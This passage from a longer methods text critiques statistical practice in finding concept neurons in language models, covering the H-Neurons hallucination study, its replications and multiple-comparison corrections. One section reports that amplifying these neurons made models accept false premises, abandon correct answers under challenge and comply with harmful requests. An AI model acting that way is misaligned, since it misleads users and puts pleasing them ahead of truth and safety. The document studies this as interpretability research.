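The units most useful to a probe were also not necessarily the ones the model used most. Antverg and Belinkov shifted units towards their average for a different value of the attribute, for example from masculine to feminine, and recorded the words the model then predicted. In multilingual BERT, the ranking by difference in averages usually worked best, although it had usually done worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests. In 37% of cases, shifting its top 50 units for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed the gender of the predicted word and nothing else about it. Setting the same units to zero never did this.

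### The H-Neurons study

Gao and colleagues looked for neurons related to hallucination, which in their study mostly means giving a false answer to a factual question. They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, without ever declining.

This removes answers that were wrong only because of random sampling, but it also means comparing easy questions with hard ones. A neuron that responds to obscure names could therefore predict false answers without playing any part in how the model makes them up.

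The H-Neurons paper measured each feed-forward neuron's CETT, which is the size of the vector the neuron adds to its block's output divided by the size of the block's whole output. It averaged CETT separately over the tokens that state the answer and over the remaining tokens. It labeled the answer tokens of false responses as positive examples and all other tokens, including those in correct answers, as negative. It trained an L1 probe on these data and named the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

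Gao and colleagues chose the penalty that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The number of H-Neurons therefore depends partly on how suppressing them affects TriviaQA performance. If suppressing them does little damage on TriviaQA, that is at least partly because Gao and colleagues selected them for it.

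They tested the probes on four sets of questions in each of six models. In 23 of the 24 tests, the H-Neurons beat an equal number of random neurons by 7 to 38 percentage points. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 neurons classified 76.9% of TriviaQA answers correctly, against 62.0% for random neurons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the H-Neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%.

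These comparisons are fair by Antverg and Belinkov's standard, since both probes are linear and use the same number of neurons. But random neurons are a weak baseline. A stronger test of localisation would remove the H-Neurons and refit the L1 probe to select from the rest.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. In the main text, they compare the H-Neurons with random neurons only in the detection tests. Without the same comparison for the multiplied activations, it's hard to tell how much of the change in behavior depends on these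 particular neurons.

### Repeating the search

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). They started with 2,000 samples per dataset and, like Gao and colleagues, kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. They fixed the penalty instead of tuning it and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which left between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons.

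They also counted refusals as incorrect answers, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded them. A question that the model declined all ten times would count as a hallucination, so some of the selected neurons could be related to declining to answer.

The table shows their results for Gemma 3 4B. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The columns to the right of AUROC are about which neurons were kept. For TriviaQA, these columns come from a second run that kept ten neurons instead of nine.

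| Dataset | Neurons kept | AUROC | Neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one | Bootstrap overlap | L1 neurons also at the top under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.81 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.97 | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.63 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

A few neurons can clearly predict false answers, at least on TriviaQA and BioASQ. MedGemma showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.96 and 0.61. The weakest results are also noisy, since another run with Gemma on NQ-Open gave 0.70 instead of 0.63.

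Cavus and colleagues went further and claimed that detection on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceeded the original results. But they compared their AUROC minus 0.5 with a different quantity, the original advantage in accuracy over random neurons. They also said the original figures came from a different model family, although the same figures appear in the original results for Gemma 3 4B.

A closer comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers, for probes trained on TriviaQA. Probes from the repeated search scored 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% in the original study. The comparison is still rough because the two studies labelled and sampled answers differently, so it supports the claim that the original result replicated but not that the repeated search improved on it.

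### Are the neurons interchangeable?

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. Each had about 348,160 potential partners, so chance alone will produce some high correlations. If the activations were independent and normally distributed, a neuron's largest chance correlation would be about 0.72 with 30 samples, 0.44 with 100 and 0.15 with 1,000.

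The 0.7 threshold is therefore meaningless with 30 samples but reliable with a few hundred. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many of their 2,000 samples per dataset survived the filter. Gao and colleagues found 1,000 questions of each kind, so a few hundred probably survived, in which case the correlations are real.

A high correlation still doesn't guarantee that the partner could replace the selected neuron, because the two might share only activity unrelated to false answers. If the selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with false answers and 0.7 with its partner, the partner's own correlation with false answers could be anything from −0.27 to 0.97.

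The bootstrap measures stability more directly. Cavus and colleagues drew new training sets from the original data with replacement, refitted the probe, and compared the resulting lists. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. If each list has ten neurons, a value of 0.47 means that two lists typically share about six. Two random lists of ten would almost never share any, so the selection is far from arbitrary, but a different sample would have changed several of the neurons chosen.

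They treated values below 0.7 as a warning sign, which is very strict for short lists because replacing one of four neurons reduces the overlap to 0.6. They acknowledged that their thresholds are guidelines without a theoretical basis.

Five bootstrap fits are also too few to say which neurons are stable. A neuron selected in 60% of fits would appear in all five about 8% of the time, and one selected in 90% of fits would do so only about 59% of the time. With a hundred fits, researchers could report how often each neuron is selected, which is more useful than an average for the whole list.

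Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar instability when they trained L1 probes with five random seeds. The average overlap across 60 experiments was 0.467, which they took as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal rather than an accident of one seed. There is certainly some signal, but the result is more worrying than they suggest. An L1 probe normally has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so the seed should make no difference unless it changes the training data or the software stops before finding that solution.

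Comparing L1 with L2 gave the most striking result. For each dataset, Cavus and colleagues took as many of the top L2 neurons as there were L1 neurons, and only 3 of the 22 L1 neurons were among them. We would expect this if the signal were spread over groups of correlated neurons, because L2 divides the weight among a group's members, which lowers each one's rank. But L2 also overlapped little with other methods in Fan and colleagues' tests on BERT, which chose among only 768 units. Low overlap therefore seems common rather than specific to hallucination.

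Together, these results make it unlikely that the selected neurons are a unique set. But the audit doesn't include the most direct test, which is to delete those neurons and refit the probe, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment neuron.

### Overlap across datasets

If hallucination had its own neurons, searches on different datasets should find many of the same ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the searches on TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, those on TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and those on BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Three of the neurons found in Gemma on TriviaQA were also found in MedGemma on BioASQ. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was shared both between datasets in Gemma and between the two models, which makes it the best candidate for further study.

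Cavus and colleagues calculated the probability that random lists would share as many neurons as theirs did. It was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the four neurons shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ, and about 1 in 10,000 for the one shared with NQ-Open. But this calculation assumes every neuron is equally likely to be selected. An L1 probe on unscaled data tends to favour neurons with large values whatever the concept, so two unrelated searches could also select some of the same neurons.

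If the probe were in effect choosing from only 1,000 neurons, lists of ten and four would share at least one about 4% of the time. Lists of ten and eight would still share four less than once in a million. The overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ is therefore convincing, while the single neuron shared with NQ-Open is weak evidence. Searching for an unrelated property, such as question length, would show how much overlap the method produces by itself.

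Different neurons could also support similar predictions. The probe trained on NQ-Open shared no neurons with the one trained on BioASQ, yet it scored an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. This is some of the best evidence in the audit that the signal is not confined to one set of neurons. However, the transferred probe would be nearly useless as a detector without recalibration. It ranked the answers fairly well, but its balanced accuracy was only 54% because its threshold was in the wrong place.

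Vaddi and Vaddi found much poorer transfer across more varied tasks. They trained probes in five models on general knowledge, law, financial sentiment, science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when probes were tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested on other domains. They concluded that different kinds of knowledge have different hallucination neurons.

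Vaddi and Vaddi labelled any incorrect answer a hallucination, including a wrong classification of a financial statement or a piece of code. If a task has only a few possible answers and the model is wrong more often when it gives one of them, a probe can predict errors partly by detecting that answer. In another task, the same answer could be more often right. This might account for transfers well below chance, such as the AUROC of 0.21 when Nemotron-Mini-4B's probe for code was applied to moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi interpreted these transfers as evidence of conflicting mechanisms. Their results show that a detector trained on trivia may fail in other domains, but not necessarily because hallucination itself differs between them.

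### Suppressing the neurons

The evidence that the model uses these neurons is the weakest part of the audit. Suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by only about one point more than suppressing random ones, and the reported p-value doesn't apply to that difference. It comes from McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong under suppression with the number that changed from wrong to right.

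In MedGemma on BioASQ, the control is even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Suppressing seven selected neurons reduced accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7% (p = 0.026), while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues wrote that random neurons did not reproduce the effect, which is true in that accuracy rose instead of falling. But if suppressing random neurons can move accuracy by 1.8 points, a change of 0.9 points is not much evidence that the selected neurons are special. The researchers would need to test many random sets to see how unusual the selected one is.

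The p-value may also be too small. The experiment used 500 questions and five random seeds. A drop of 0.9 points is only four or five questions in 500, which is too few for an exact McNemar test to give a p-value of 0.026, so the test presumably combines the answers from all five seeds. If the seeds reused some of the same questions, those answers are not independent.

The direction of the effect is also ambiguous. If the neurons promoted false answers, suppressing them might make the model decline more questions, and the audit would count those refusals as errors. Suppressing them would also lower accuracy if they helped the model recall facts. Reporting false answers and refusals separately would help distinguish these cases. Amplifying the neurons also lowered accuracy slightly in both models, so the number of correct answers does not simply rise or fall with their activity.

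Gao and colleagues' causal claim was about compliance, which neither the audit nor Vaddi and Vaddi measured. Vaddi and Vaddi instead tested whether changing the selected neurons' activations affected factual errors in three models, with random neurons as a control. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers within a domain by about 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activations had no significant effect.

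## Setting the significance threshold across thousands of neurons

If a researcher tests all 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B at p < 0.05 for a concept that none of them responds to, about 17,400 will pass. A stricter threshold admits fewer unrelated neurons but also excludes more that do respond to the concept. There are several statistical procedures for choosing the threshold, which limit different kinds of error. All of them depend on a null hypothesis, and a neuron that easily passes against one can fail against another that is closer to what the researcher wants to claim.

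### How many discoveries are false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 neurons are tuned to a concept and the test has a power of 80%. At a threshold of 0.05, 80 of the tuned neurons pass, and so do 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. So 495 of the 575 neurons that pass, or 86%, are false positives. The threshold limits false positives to 5% of the unrelated neurons, but they can still make up most of the neurons that pass.

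The share of discoveries that are false depends heavily on how common tuned neurons are, and it is highest when few neurons pass. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were tuned, 4,000 tuned neurons and 250 unrelated ones would pass, and only 6% of the discoveries would be false. Enkhbayar's search for Melville neurons, in which 83% passed at 0.05, is closer to this case. If all the neurons were unrelated, about 5% would pass, so at most about 6% of the list is due to chance if the p-values are valid.

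The table shows how the results of the first example, with 100 tuned neurons, change as the threshold gets stricter. The numbers are averages over many searches, calculated on the assumption that all the tuned neurons have the same effect size.

| Threshold | Tuned neurons that pass | Unrelated neurons that pass | Share of discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 0.001 | 31 | 10 | 24% |
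| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% (about 0.00006) | 11 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Bonferroni (0.000005) | 4 | 0.05 | 1% |

The last two thresholds remove nearly all the false positives but miss most of the tuned neurons. More data would largely solve this. With four times as many inputs, about 85 of the 100 tuned neurons would pass even the Bonferroni threshold. Researchers can often get that much data, because running a few thousand more sentences through a language model takes little compute.

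### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 1.4 in ten million, which corresponds to a t of about 5.3 in a large sample. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive, to at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. The guarantee holds however strongly the neurons are correlated.

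A neuron with a d of 0.5 has an 80% chance of passing at a threshold of 0.05 when there are 64 inputs on each side. At the Bonferroni threshold for Gemma 3 4B, the same chance requires about 300 inputs on each side.

The number of tests has to include everything the researcher tried. Searching 459,000 neurons for five personality traits involves about 2.3 million tests, and if the researcher tries three prompt formats and reports the best one, that number triples. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looked for interpretable neurons in models of tabular data, counted tests this way. For each neuron-concept pair, it took the smaller of two p-values and multiplied it by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons and C is the number of concepts.

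A Bonferroni correction can't fix p-values that are wrong to begin with. In the earlier example of 100 texts with 50 tokens each, treating the tokens as independent made t about 3.3 times too large. An unrelated neuron then reaches the threshold of 5.3 if its correctly computed t is only about 1.6, and about 11% of unrelated neurons will have a t at least that large. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 38,000 false positives after a correction that should almost always leave none.

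### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Researchers who expect to find hundreds of neurons may be willing to accept a few false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the neurons declared significant. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th with a cut-off of i/m × 0.05. They then find the largest p-value that is at or below its cut-off, and declare that neuron and every neuron with a smaller p-value significant.

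Here is an example with ten neurons.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below the cut-off? | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0.062 | 0.030 | no | 0.103 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.035 | no | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.040 | no | 0.475 |
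| 9 | 0.640 | 0.045 | no | 0.711 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.050 | no | 0.870 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its cut-off, so the first four neurons are significant, including the third, which missed its own cut-off. Five would have passed without correction, and two with Bonferroni.

The fourth neuron, with a p-value of 0.019, illustrates the reasoning. If all ten neurons were unrelated, we would expect 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them to have a p-value of 0.019 or less. Four do, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.19 / 4, or just under 5%. The adjusted p-value is based on the same calculation. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which used the procedure in tests of language models' preferences, gives it as the smallest value of p × m / j at the neuron's own rank or any later rank j, where m is the number of tests and p is the p-value at rank j.

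The threshold depends on how many neurons pass. If 1,000 neurons in Gemma 3 4B pass, the threshold is about 0.00014, which is 1,000 times higher than the Bonferroni threshold. Those 1,000 neurons will include up to about 50 false positives on average.

Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% limits the average share of false findings over many searches, but the share in any one list can be much higher. If no neuron is related to the concept, a search will return nothing at least 95% of the time, but any list it does return will be entirely false. Correlated neurons make the share vary more between searches because near-duplicates tend to pass or fail together. The 5% limit also applies only to the full list. If a researcher picks out the 30 neurons that look most interesting, more than 5% of those may be false.

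Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide which parts of an input mattered to a model's prediction. They note that the procedure is valid when tests are independent and under many kinds of positive dependence, but not under every kind of dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is always valid, but it divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) used this version to test 6,320 possible connections between 80 biological neurons, which gives a divisor of about 9.3. For the neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the divisor would be about 13.3. Burns and colleagues found that the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controlled the error rate well enough in their simulations, and it is probably adequate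 for most neuron searches too.

### Shuffling the labels and keeping the largest score

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neurons are correlated. If two neurons always have the same activation, testing both is no more likely to produce a false positive than testing one, but the correction still counts two tests. A permutation test on the largest score avoids this problem.

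The researcher randomly shuffles the "with the concept" and "without the concept" labels among the inputs and recalculates every neuron's score. They record the largest score in the model, then repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. A neuron is significant if its score with the real labels is higher than 95% of these maximums. Like the Bonferroni correction, this keeps the probability of any false positive to about 5%.

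Each shuffle must give the same labels to every neuron, so that the activations for each input stay together and correlated neurons stay correlated. If Gemma's 348,160 neurons were really 1,000 groups of exact duplicates, the required t would fall from about 5.3 to about 4.1. A neuron would then need about a third fewer inputs to have an 80% chance of passing.

This method also needs far fewer shuffles than calculating a separate permutation p-value for each neuron. With B shuffles, a p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold for Gemma 3 4B would require about seven million shuffles. The largest-score method works with 1,000, and the model runs only once because the activations don't change between shuffles.

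The scores need to be on a common scale, such as the t-statistic. If they were raw differences in activation, a few neurons with huge activations would produce the largest score in every shuffle and set a threshold too high for the other neurons to reach.

The shuffle also has to preserve the similarity between related inputs. If each text has 50 tokens, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole texts. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings over time. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons whose activity is related to an animal's behaviour, was checked on behavioural records shifted by 25% to 75% of the session, which leaves their pattern over time almost intact. A second check paired one mouse's brain activity with the behaviour of another mouse recorded on the same day. At p < 0.001, about one neuron-behaviour pair in a thousand should pass in data like these,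 and a higher rate would mean that the p-values are too small.

### Keeping a fixed share

Many neuron studies, such as Harada and Hamada's, instead rank the neurons and keep a fixed number or share from the top. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* set its cut-off at a chosen percentile of all the model's overlap scores, so that the cut-off would adjust to models with different typical scores.

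A rule that keeps a fixed percentage of the top-ranked neurons returns just as many neurons when the labels are random, so it limits neither the family-wise error rate nor the false discovery rate. If it keeps the top 1% of neurons in Gemma 3 4B, all 3,482 could be false positives, or it could leave out another 50,000 tuned neurons.

A researcher can easily estimate the false positives from such a rule, though, by shuffling the labels many times and counting how many neurons, on average, score at least as high as the lowest-scoring neuron kept. If 35 do, about 1% of the 3,482 neurons kept are probably false positives, while a count of 1,700 would mean that about half could be. Even a dataset as small as Harada and Hamada's 60 statements allows enough shuffles, because its labels can be rearranged in over a trillion ways.

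In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tested a fixed-share rule on OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code. He looked for neurons that respond to elements of Python, such as the "for" loop. For each element, he kept the 5% of neurons (7,373) with the largest standardised responses, then repeated the selection with a second set of prompts generated from the same specification. Two random sets of neurons this size would overlap by 5%, but the typical overlap in the trained model was about 84%. That figure is probably somewhat too high because both sets of prompts used the same core pieces of code with different surroundings.

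Correcting the significance threshold does not make the selected neurons' scores accurate, and neither does getting a repeatable list, because the researcher still chose those neurons for their high scores in that sample.

### Which null hypothesis?

A small p-value is evidence against one particular null hypothesis. Researchers can choose from several, and what they can claim depends on the choice.

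| Baseline | What the researcher keeps | Claim supported by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The inputs and their activations | The neuron's activation is related to the labels |
| Pseudo-concept | Inputs in coherent but meaningless groups | The neuron is more selective than neurons found for an arbitrary group |
| Control task | The words | The neuron responds to more than the identity of the words |
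| Random rotation of the layer | All the information in the layer | Single neurons matter, and not only the layer as a whole |
| Random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training produced the relation |

Shuffled labels are usually the easiest baseline to beat. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) used them to check its linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. Wilam used them on 31 Python elements, and for each, the network's real response was at least 7.2 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label responses. That rules out chance in the selection of prompts. But any consistent difference between two sets of inputs, including length or punctuation, can beat this baseline.

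A pseudo-concept, which is a group of unrelated words treated as a concept, provides a stricter baseline. Suppose a researcher is looking for neurons selective for cities and has twenty sentences about each of ten cities. For the baseline, they could choose ten unrelated nouns, such as "ladder" and "vinegar", collect twenty sentences about each, and search for neurons selective for that group. Sentences about the same noun produce similar activations, so a neuron that responds strongly to two or three of the nouns can get a high score for the whole group. The best neuron for a meaningless group therefore tends to score higher than the best neuron for randomly labelled sentences. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, single-neuron selectivity on new inputs was below the pseudo-concept baseline for several concepts, so those neurons are poor evidence that the model has neurons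 for these concepts.

A control task checks whether a neuron or probe only recognises particular words. Antverg and Belinkov, for example, used randomly labelled words. Wilam applied the same idea to single neurons. He took a neuron's response to the word "for" at the start of a loop and subtracted its response to "for" in a comment, a string or a name. A neuron that responds to the word wherever it occurs scores near zero.

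Randomly rotating a layer's activations replaces each neuron with a mixture of all the layer's neurons. A probe that uses the whole layer can do just as well afterwards, but a concept represented by one neuron is now spread over thousands of coordinates. If the best mixtures are as selective as the best neurons, there is no reason to attribute the concept to individual neurons. Rotation is therefore a useful baseline for claims that individual neurons represent concepts, although neuron studies seldom include it.

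### The dead salmon

In the best-known demonstration of uncorrected testing, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon with functional MRI in 2009. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and estimates activity in each from changes in blood oxygen. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels.

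Bennett and colleagues compared periods when the salmon was shown photographs with periods of rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and requiring at least three voxels in a cluster. They found one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, nothing was significant, even at a lenient 25%. Failing to correct for multiple comparisons was a common mistake at the time, made in 67 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008.

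*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its simplest demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about language. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Several components correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

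The correlations closely parallel the salmon result because they are weak and, according to the paper, unlikely to survive correction for multiple comparisons. The successful probe is a different problem, which correction can't remove because the random network's activations really do predict sentiment.

The paper therefore recommends treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a probe, one alternative is that it would do just as well on a network with random weights. To test this, the researcher trains the same probe on B random networks and calculates p = (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k is the number of random networks on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained network. If the probe does worse on all of them, 20 random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

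That is enough for one probe but not for a separate test of each of 348,160 neurons. Also, no neuron in a random network corresponds to, say, neuron 4146 in layer 16 of the trained one. The sensible comparison is between whole searches, for example the number of neurons that pass in the trained model versus the number that pass in each random one.

The paper also discusses how several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, as when correlated neurons are interchangeable in a probe. No choice of threshold solves this deeper problem. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and this seems right. A researcher can reasonably use a lenient threshold to find neurons worth examining, provided they don't report the resulting list as a finding.

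### What an untrained network already contains

The paper applied its test to three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. With a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.

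A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average over a sentence retains information about which words it contains, though in scrambled form. As long as the network keeps the words distinguishable, a probe can learn from labelled examples that sentences containing "awful" are usually negative, even though the network itself is untrained.

For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The baseline kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. Near the end of the network, the trained layers did better than the random ones by a clearly significant margin. The model also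 learned any geography in the word vectors, but the baseline includes it, so the comparison measures only what the later layers add.

Wilam's untrained baseline shows the same thing for code. In the untrained network, a probe on the residual stream distinguished the two uses of a word with a median accuracy of 65%, and a probe on the feed-forward neurons did so with 80%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50%. The lists of top neurons from the two sets of prompts overlapped by 28%, well above the 5% expected by chance. Training made a large difference, raising probe accuracy to nearly 100% and the overlap to 84%, but an untrained network would also have produced "significant" neurons.

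*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related result for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Standard measures of how interpretable the features are did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. The paper considers two explanations. The text may already have a sparse structure that a random network preserves, or the random network may amplify or even create such structure.

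The main reply to the dead salmon argument is that a random network, unlike the salmon, is processing the input, so its activations contain real information about it. If a neuron in an untrained model reliably distinguishes "Year: 1500" from "Number: 1500", that is not a false positive, because the relation exists and will hold for new numbers. The researcher makes a mistake only by claiming that the model learned to represent time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this. It warns against concluding that layers lack grammatical information because they fail to beat the random baseline, and it treats the improvement over that baseline as the quantity of interest.

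I would put most reports of concept-selective neurons on the side that needs the baseline.

Papers that report interpretable neurons usually describe them as something the model has developed, and that claim requires evidence that an untrained model doesn't have them. Failing to beat an untrained baseline is weaker evidence that training added nothing, because a probe on averaged activations from 1,000 sentences may be too crude to detect what it added. In the sentiment experiment, the later layers did show a clear upward trend relative to the random networks.

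### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with artificial features called Model-X knockoffs. The researcher generates each knockoff without using the labels, but it should have the same correlations with the other features as the real feature it imitates. If a real feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, a regression that includes the feature and its knockoff should be equally likely to favour either one.

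Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M. He kept the 512 most active features, recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and generated a knockoff for each feature. He then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to predict sentiment from all 1,024 features and knockoffs. For each feature he calculated W, its absolute weight minus that of its knockoff.

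The knockoffs provide an estimate of the number of false positives. An irrelevant feature is as likely to have a W of −0.2 as of 0.2, so the number of strongly negative values is a rough estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a threshold τ, the procedure adds one to the number of features with a W at or below −τ and divides by the number at or above τ. It chooses the smallest τ that keeps this ratio at or below the target rate. With a target of 10%, τ was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, because 12 would have pushed the ratio above 10%.

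This guarantee depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model, which matches the features' means and correlations but not the shape of their distributions. Sparse-autoencoder features are zero on many inputs and normally never negative. The feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of inputs. Values drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would be negative at least 41% of the time and almost never exactly zero.

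The mismatch could produce false positives that the negative values of W don't reveal. Suppose sentiment depends on whether two features are active together, and a third feature is active only when they are. Given the first two, the third adds no information, so it should not count as a discovery. But a linear regression can't represent the combination from the first two alone, so it gives weight to the third. The third feature's Gaussian knockoff reproduces only linear relations between features, which makes it a poorer substitute, so W will tend to be positive.

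The guarantee relies on a Gaussian surrogate, as stated in the abstract, so the introduction's claim of "no assumptions about feature independence or normality" is wrong. A good check would be to keep the real features, generate artificial labels from a known subset of them, and count how often the procedure selects features outside that subset. Until someone does this, 10% is the target error rate and may not be the actual one.

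The procedure doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that about 75% of the examined features are noise or spurious correlations. It tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so two features that both track sentiment closely could fail because each makes the other redundant. Features with real but weak effects could fail too. The paper is also wrong to suggest that the features with the most negative W are "misleading", since irrelevant features should produce some negative values by chance under this method.

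Knockoffs test whether a feature is related to a label, given the other features. Burns and colleagues point out that if a researcher replaces the label with the model's own output, the null hypothesis is almost always false, because changing any feature in a dense network changes the output at least slightly. Enkhbayar avoids this problem by using human sentiment labels, so his 129 features are candidates for carrying information about sentiment, but his results don't show that Pythia uses them.

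### Testing groups of correlated neurons

When neurons duplicate each other, a test of what each one adds can miss them all. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduced CUTTIE, a procedure that tests groups first. It arranges the units of a layer in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. The top is the whole layer, each branch splits into two smaller groups, and the ends are single units.

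Testing starts at the top of the tree and continues into a branch only if the group above it was significant. The null hypothesis for each group is that its units have no information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer has. The threshold is 0.05 times the group's share of the layer. In a layer of 10,240 neurons, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.005 for a group of 1,024, and about 0.000005 for a single neuron, which is also the Bonferroni threshold. This keeps the family-wise error rate across the tree at 5%, as long as each p-value is valid and the researcher builds the tree from separate data.

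In simulations with 32 units, CUTTIE's error rate stayed close to 5%. Its advantage over testing single units was clearest for pairs of units that responded to patterns with a correlation of 0.9. It found a group within almost every pair even with the smallest sample of 200, while tests of single units needed at least 2,000. In the smaller samples, it usually couldn't identify which unit of the pair mattered, so it reported the pair. Most of the hallucination neurons had a highly correlated partner that the probe left out, so for neurons like these, reporting groups would reflect the evidence better than listing single neurons.

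The simulations also included a rule that kept a fixed number of top-ranked units, and it selected at least one wrong unit almost every time. The rule ranked units by their average activation or relevance, without using the target, which made the comparison harsher than necessary. Ranking units by the strength of their relation to the target would have done better.

Testing each unit separately, without accounting for the others, also had an error rate near 100% in one simulation, where some units responded to patterns that had no effect on the target but often occurred with patterns that did. Those units were correlated with the target, so selecting them counts as an error only under CUTTIE's null hypothesis. A researcher looking for units that predict the target would have been right to keep them.

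The only real network in the paper predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible that stretch of DNA is in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. CUTTIE selected 112 of the network's 352 units, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5% across five layers. The scores here were estimates of how much each unit contributed to a prediction. Many of the selected units responded to DNA patterns that biologists already associate with the relevant cell types. This is encouraging independent evidence, although the error guarantee doesn't cover that matching.

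CUTTIE would be much harder to apply to a language model. To test a group of units, it predicts both the target and the group's scores from all the other units in the layer, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The p-values are valid only if those predictions are good, which is realistic with a few hundred units and thousands of DNA sequences. But with 10,240 neurons in a layer and 2,000 prompts, there are more predictors than observations, and poor predictions could leave correlations in the errors that look like new information.

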